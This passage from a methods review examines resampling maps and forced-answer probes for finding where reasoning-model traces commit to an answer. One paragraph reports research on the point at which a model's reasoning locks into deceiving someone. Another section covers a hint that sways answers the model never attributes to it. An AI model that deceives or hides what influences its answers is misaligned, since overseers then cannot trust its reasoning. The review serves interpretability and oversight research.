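The objection is strongest against maps with widely spaced positions, such as Bulut's, which are spaced logarithmically from 16 to 8,192 tokens. Moving one token along the text gives a rollout only one more token of room, which raises the chance of success by at most 0.13 percentage points in the example with the 3,000-token solutions. On a map of every token, the length limit therefore produces a gradual rise rather than a jump at a single word. The exception is a word that changes how long the solution will be. If a model chooses between a short method and a long one, a tight limit can make that choice look decisive even though both methods lead to the right answer.

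The restart control also measures something different from a map. It tests whether continuing from a prefix works better than an equal amount of fresh reasoning, while a fork is a place where the odds change as the text goes on. A text's chance of success can fall and recover without ever exceeding that of a fresh attempt, and the tokens where it changes are still forks.

The test doesn't cover forks into wrong answers, because Bulut only looked for gains in the chance of a correct answer. After GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" in its answer to the question about the actress, starting again would have been much better than continuing. The restart control would correctly show no value in that prefix, even though the token determined the answer.

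Bulut's results come from one set of mathematics problems and two small models, both compressed to 4 bits, with one base text for each pair of model and problem. The two models also failed for different reasons. Among the more recent problems that Ministral-3 didn't solve almost immediately, the share it solved from scratch rose from 0 to 79 per cent as the length limit increased from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. For Gemma-4, the share stayed between 10 and 12 per cent. A length limit can hardly explain many jumps in a model that doesn't benefit from a higher one, so the objection has to be checked separately for each model.

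### Rollouts that never reach an answer

A tight token limit can distort even a single point on a map. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo first limited the text to 1,024 tokens. Under that limit, the model seemed to make the mistake less often when it reasoned before answering, with error rates of 45 to 95 per cent of rollouts depending on the system prompt.

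Reasoning appeared to help because unfinished rollouts were counted as rollouts that didn't make the mistake. Jo read the 35 rollouts that contained no recommendation and found that 31 had stopped in the middle of the reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no rollouts ran out of room, and the rate of wrong answers was 85 to 100 per cent, about the same as without reasoning.

Rollouts that end before reaching an answer can look like a fork on a map. One of the sharp shifts that Bigelow and colleagues show for the DeepSeek model in *Forking Fast* occurs where the rollouts stop reaching an answer. The sentence there changes whether the model answers within 1,536 tokens, but it may not change the answer the model would eventually give.

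A token limit can greatly reduce measured accuracy, even in ordinary tests. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2 per cent of a model's answers, and the model's accuracy was 51.6 per cent. A limit of 512 tokens cut off only 3 per cent, and accuracy rose to 92.0 per cent. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that on school-level mathematics problems with a 512-token limit, 99.0 per cent of finished answers were correct, compared with 31.8 per cent of those cut off. Part of this gap must come from the difficulty of the problems, because harder ones tend to need longer answers.

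Rollouts that reach the length limit before finishing can distort the map whether a researcher counts them as wrong or discards them. Suppose 54 of 100 rollouts are correct, 6 are wrong and 40 are unfinished. Counting the unfinished ones as wrong gives a success rate of 54 per cent, and discarding them gives 90 per cent. Without the limit, the rate could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, ignoring sampling error. The share of unfinished rollouts normally falls at later positions in the text, because less work remains, so either choice can add a slope to the map that has nothing to do with the reasoning.

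Token limits may have distorted Ko and colleagues' maps for the hardest problems. On AIME 2025, they allowed 8,192 tokens for the base text but only 4,096 for each rollout, so rollouts starting early in a long text couldn't always reach the original's length. If unfinished rollouts counted as failures, the measured success rate would be too low near the start and rise later. This can't easily create false cliffs, which are drops in success, but it could hide real ones early in the text.

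### What a trustworthy map should report

Researchers should report the number of rollouts at each position on a map, the number of positions compared, and the standard error of the steps, which depends on how close the probabilities are to 50%. A 40-point step means little if it is the largest of 1,000 steps and each estimate comes from 20 rollouts. If the map covers only every hundredth token, a jump identifies a stretch of text rather than a single word.

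The map should plot unfinished rollouts separately from wrong answers. If the line for unfinished rollouts changes at the same place as a jump, the researcher can repeat the rollouts there with a higher length limit to see whether the jump remains. To claim that the text up to that point contains progress a fresh attempt would lack, the researcher also needs to compare the rollouts with restarts of the same total length.

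The probability of the token at each jump gives another check that needs no extra computation. By the 1 − p limit, a token with a probability of 95 per cent can cause a jump of at most 5 points, so a 30-point jump there must be an error or belong to a neighbouring position.

The best test of a jump is to run new rollouts from just before and just after it, as Ko and colleagues did to check their cliff tokens. This takes fewer rollouts than mapping the whole text precisely. For a 1,000-token text, a rough map with 20 rollouts per position takes 20,000 rollouts. Testing the ten most promising jumps with 400 new rollouts on each side takes another 8,000 and reduces the standard error of each jump to about 3.5 percentage points. A difference of 10 percentage points is then statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, even after correcting for ten tests.

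## Whether the outcome turns at one point or by degrees

New rollouts can show that a jump in the odds is real, but a text can also reach its outcome without any large jump. A search for the most decisive sentence will always return one, because every series of numbers has a largest step. If the odds usually change gradually, that sentence explains little about the outcome.

The disagreement is over whether the chance of an answer jumps at one point or rises gradually, and finding a commitment point doesn't settle it. If the chance rises by one percentage point per sentence from 0 to 100, it still passes 90 per cent at one particular sentence and stays above it.

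### Sudden confidence in forced answers

The strongest claim for sharp turns comes from Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They studied three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B, on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. After every sentence they took a forced answer by greedy decoding. They recorded it together with the model's confidence p_i, which is the probability of the most likely first token of an answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

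i* = argmax_i (p_i − p_{i−1})

Every trace has a boundary by this definition, even if confidence climbs evenly. The evidence for a sharp turn is how much larger the largest rise is than the second largest. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 problems, it was typically 4.6 times as large, while an even climb would give a ratio near 1. Most confidence values were also close to either the level without any reasoning or the level after all of it.

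The forced answer often settled early. Gemma-4 reached this boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from them whether the answer has settled.

To test whether the later text matters, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, 95 per cent of the forced answers stayed the same. When they cut the text at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, only 61 per cent stayed the same. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because the first test leaves the text before the boundary intact, and that text already leads to the answer, while the second removes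 the later text, where the model might have noticed the errors. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so the later text has some effect.

Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to detect from the model's activations that the answer had settled. On MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39 per cent of the reasoning tokens and kept 89 per cent of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent. These savings are useful whether or not the answer turned at a single sentence.

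### What interrupting the model changes

If a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, its answers can change abruptly at a point where resampling shows no change in the outcome. Suppose a model solves a problem in every rollout, but needs a 30-sentence calculation to do it. The chance of a correct final answer is 100 per cent throughout, so the text has no fork. Forced answers are wrong until the result appears in sentence 30 and right afterwards, because that is when the answer becomes available.

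The study's selection of traces favours such cases. The researchers dropped traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. This suits a study of what reasoning contributes, but it excludes many traces in which forced answers would barely change.

Forced answers can also look settled when they aren't. In many traces the model was confident in an answer it later dropped. Scalena and colleagues call such an answer a mid-guess. The average probability of a mid-guess was 0.69, and traces with at least one were more than twice as long as the others. A mid-guess can look the same as a final answer at the moment of interruption, and a reader needs the rest of the trace to tell them apart.

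Some mid-guesses may just be the number the model has reached when it is made to answer in the middle of a calculation. Separate gpt-oss-20b traces of the same MATH-500 problem shared most of their mid-guesses, with a median Jaccard score of 0.71. The researchers interpret mid-guesses as hypotheses the model considers, but they also describe Gemma-4 giving 21 partway through a solution that ends in 21 + 56 − 7 = 70.

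This effect can be large in addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from different stages of training. The table shows the share of 100 sums that two of these versions answered correctly before any reasoning, after two-thirds of their own reasoning, and after all of it.

| Version of the model | Without reasoning | After two-thirds | After all of it |
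|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 17% | 95% |

A resampling map would not show this dip. Each finished trace is itself one rollout from its own two-thirds mark, and 90 of the first version's traces and 97 of the second's ended in the correct answer. Leaving aside rollouts that never finish, the average chance of success at that mark must therefore have been close to 90 per cent for the first version and 97 per cent for the second. Nearly all of the dip comes from interrupting the model while its sums are half-finished.

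In a related test on longer sums, Dalton looked for the point after which the forced answer stayed correct. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 19 per cent of the traces had passed that point, whichever version wrote the text and whichever version answered. So forced answers don't always settle early, and when they settle depends on the text at the point of interruption.

An agent's choice of action doesn't always settle suddenly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model reasoned before each move, then chose left, right, up or down. To track its preferred move, the researchers made it choose at 98,310 points in its reasoning, across 1,276 moves. The preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the typical trace, but it had changed 6.0 times on average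 before that. The researchers describe the process as gradual.

The average curve is weak evidence that the outcome changes by degrees. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, but the average would rise in a straight line even if every trace jumped from 0 to 100 per cent at a random place. The repeated changes of preference are better evidence against a single turn, although the preferred move can switch back and forth between two nearly equal options without much change in the odds.

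Scalena and colleagues used the same model and also forced its answers, so forcing alone can't explain the sharp turns they found. The task probably matters, because all four moves are available from the start and the model only has to compare them, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem may not be available until a calculation ends.

Okcu and colleagues also show that a settled preference can still change. In cases where the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 95 per cent, adding a sentence saying that its second choice was correct made it switch 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of all cases. So an answer may stay the same through the rest of a trace only because the model wrote nothing that contradicted it.

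### A hint that works through many small nudges

The clearest case of gradual change comes from *Thought Branches*, in which Macar and colleagues used full rollouts to study how a hint can influence a model that never mentions it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

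They then moved the reasoning to a prompt without the hint:

1. Cut the trace after sentence i.
2. Put the first i sentences after the original question, with the hint removed.
3. Sample 100 rollouts and count how many end in the hinted answer.
4. Repeat this for every sentence.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted passage got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. Macar and colleagues go further in their March 2026 slides, saying there is "no single pivot point". With 100 rollouts, the standard error of the change from one length to the next is at most about 7 percentage points, so they could have missed small jumps but not a jump of 40 points.

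The rise alone is weak evidence about the hint, because the researchers chose traces that end in the hinted answer. That answer's share has to approach 100 per cent by the end, as it would in a trace that reached the same answer without a hint. The shape of the rise is more informative. A comparison with such unhinted traces would show whether that shape is typical of hints or of these questions in general.

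Macar and colleagues attribute the shape to "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices. Suppose, for example, that the model can recall either of two facts, and that the chance of B is 60 per cent after the first and 40 per cent after the second. Without the hint, it picks each fact half the time, so the chance of B averages 50 per cent. If the hint makes it pick the first fact 60 per cent of the time, the average rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Each such choice adds only two percentage points, but a long trace contains many choices, so the effect can add up.

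### Sharp turns that a smooth trace leaves out

The chance of an answer can rise smoothly even when the reasoning had forks. Macar and colleagues also found that the model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often with the hint. Suppose that at each of 30 sentences, a model without the hint has a 5 per cent chance of writing "Wait", noticing its mistake and giving the right answer. If it never does, it answers B, so the chance of B at the start is 0.95^30, or 21 per cent. In a trace that ends in B, this chance rises to 100 per cent in steps of at most five points, but in a trace where the model writes "Wait", the chance of B falls to zero at that word.

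The hint could work by making sharp turns rarer. In an invented example, a 30-sentence trace ends in B unless the word "Wait" appears, and the hint lowers the chance of "Wait" from 5 to 3.5 per cent per sentence. The share of B answers then rises from 21 to 34 per cent. Someone who looked only at the traces that end in B would see influence spread over 30 sentences, while the other traces would show a single decisive word.

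If the chance of success starts at 50 per cent and the text ends in a clear success or failure, the squared changes in that chance from sentence to sentence must add up to 0.25 on average. A steady climb of one percentage point per sentence for 50 sentences adds up to only 0.005. Steady drift therefore can't be typical of texts sampled from the model when the outcome is uncertain at the start. Some texts must have larger changes, or the odds must go back and forth many times. The transplanted traces can drift more because the model wrote them under a different prompt from the one used for the rollouts.

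### What a steady rise or a lock-in point leaves open

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, also cut traces at different lengths and recorded the distribution of answers. Bulut summarizes their finding as commitment that rises steadily as the prefix gets longer. This fits the gradual view, but a steady rise across many traces could also come from sharp turns at different points in each trace.

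Merrill and Srivastava (2026) apply resampling to deception in *The Point of No Return*. As Bulut describes it, they keep part of a model's reasoning fixed and sample many continuations to find where a deceptive outcome locks in. Knowing that point is useful for interrupting a model before it deceives someone. But the probability of deception can rise gradually or suddenly before the outcome locks in, so the lock-in point alone doesn't identify the text that made deception likely, which may come much earlier.

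Bulut offers a different argument against the idea that a text crosses once from unsolvable to solvable. Bulut made four more attempts at each of 148 positions where one to three of the first four had succeeded. After all eight attempts, 55 of these positions had three to five successes. Because the first four attempts determined which positions were selected, Bulut also checked the new four separately, and 58 per cent of the positions again had one to three successes.

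It does show that many prefixes leave the outcome undecided. But a position just before a sharp fork also has an intermediate chance of success, as in the head-of-state example before the model writes the year. Distinguishing a fork from a gradual drift requires measuring the chance of success at successive positions in the same text.

### Measuring how concentrated the movement is

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez i Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) do this with full rollouts. They sampled 16 rollouts at every 16th token of texts up to 600 tokens long, using 16 open models on four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. The models have 1.5 to 34 billion parameters and are mostly older ones such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The resulting series of answer distributions is a resampling map with widely spaced positions.

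Several numbers summarize each map. If o_k is the answer distribution at the k-th measured position and there are K steps, the size of a step is its total variation distance, and the total movement V is the sum of the steps:

J_k = TV(o_k, o_{k+1})

V = Σ_k J_k

A further score shows whether a few steps account for the movement:

PR = V² / (K · Σ_k J_k²)

PR is 1/20, or 0.05, if all the movement happens in one of 20 steps, and 1 if it is spread equally across them, so a low PR means a sharp turn. The researchers also measure how direct the path was by dividing the distance between the first and last distributions by V, the total movement. If the chance of an answer rises from 20 to 80 per cent and falls back to 50, the total movement is 0.9 and the distance is 0.3, so the directness is 0.33.

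The time of commitment is the first position from which one answer accounts for at least 80 per cent of the rollouts through to the end of the text. It is given as a share of the text's length, and is undefined if no answer accounts for at least 80 per cent at the end.

With only 16 rollouts, sampling error makes sharp turns look gradual. Suppose the probability of an answer jumps from 20 to 80 per cent at one of 20 steps and is constant before and after. The true movement is 0.6 and the true PR is 0.05. Sampling error adds about 0.11 to the movement at each of the other 19 steps, so the measured movement is about 2.7 and the measured PR about 0.5. Sampling error can also make commitment appear too late. If the probability of an answer is 85 per cent at each of 15 positions, the estimate falls below 80 per cent at about one position in five. In 97 per cent of such texts, this happens at least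 once and delays the measured commitment, even though the true probability never changes.

This affects the comparison between models. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues report that the most accurate combinations of model and benchmark had less movement per step, more concentrated movement and earlier commitment, while those with the shortest texts showed the opposite. But an accurate model gives nearly the same answer in every rollout, so there is little sampling error. Text length also affects the PR. A single jump would give a PR of 0.07 in the accurate combinations, which averaged 240 tokens (about 15 steps), and 0.25 in the short ones, which averaged 56 tokens (about four steps).

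The same caution applies to the results on training and temperature. Instruction-tuned models showed less movement and earlier commitment than their base models, and a higher temperature increased movement and delayed commitment. Both effects are plausible, but they would also appear if only the spread of the answers changed, because a wider spread means more sampling error.

Differences between traces of the same model on the same benchmark were the largest source of variation in every measure, accounting for about half of the variance in PR and nearly two-thirds in commitment time. Some of this variation is noise, and some comes from differences between questions. Still, it would be a mistake to label a whole model or benchmark sharp or gradual.

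### What answer entropy hides

The entropy of the answer distribution, or answer entropy, is different from next-token entropy:

H(o_t) = −Σ_a o_t(a) log o_t(a)

Answer entropy measures uncertainty about the final answer rather than the next word, and estimating it requires rollouts. In the head-of-state example, answer entropy is 0.68 nats just before the year, when the final answer has a 41 per cent chance of being "Queen Elizabeth". It falls to 0.20 after "2021" and is still 0.20 at the later choice between "so" and "therefore", although next-token entropy is 0.67 at both choices.

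Answer entropy can fall sharply at a fork, but Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues prove that its value at every position doesn't determine how the answer probabilities changed. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so swapping the answers they belong to leaves it the same. If one text keeps answer A at 90 per cent and B at 10, and another starts there but moves to A at 10 and B at 90, the entropy is 0.33 nats before and after in both.

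Entropy is worst at detecting the sharpest turns. If the odds move gradually from answer A to answer B, they pass through an even split, where entropy peaks at 0.69, but if they flip at one token, the entropy doesn't change. The researchers also compared different models' traces of the same question and found that traces with similar entropy curves could have different leading answers, so finding forks requires tracking the probability of each answer.

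### Which outcomes turn on one point

Single forks are easiest to find where a text states a fact once and then relies on it. The year in the head-of-state example, the name "Mia" and the wrong factor of 1,092 are all of this kind. Most of Llama-3-8B's short answers in *Forking Fast* had no large step, even though short answers leave little room to reverse an earlier choice.

Influence is more often spread out where the model weighs many considerations, as in the hinted questions. In the résumé experiment, the strongest group of remarks raised the chance of an interview by only 7.5 points on average, though an average over similar sentences can hide a few large effects. In the invented criminal cases, however, some single sentences greatly changed the odds of a guilty verdict. How spread out the influence is seems to depend more on whether one consideration is enough to decide the task than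 on whether the task calls for judgement.

Long mathematical reasoning can show both patterns. A new plan can raise the chance of success at one sentence, as in the problem with the 19 bits, and later checks can then raise or lower it. The choice of method matters most here, because forced answers change when a result appears, while full rollouts change when the plan behind it appears. The early boundaries in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* are therefore good evidence about when an answer becomes available, but weak evidence that one sentence decided it.

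Running both measurements on the same traces would separate these effects. The comparison would need hundreds of rollouts per position to distinguish drift from noise, and traces with different endings to capture turns that don't appear in a smooth trace. Bulut proposes studying whether success curves are gradual or stepped and thinks the existing data are sufficient. But those data include only four to eight attempts at widely spaced positions, so they could reveal only large changes over long stretches of text.
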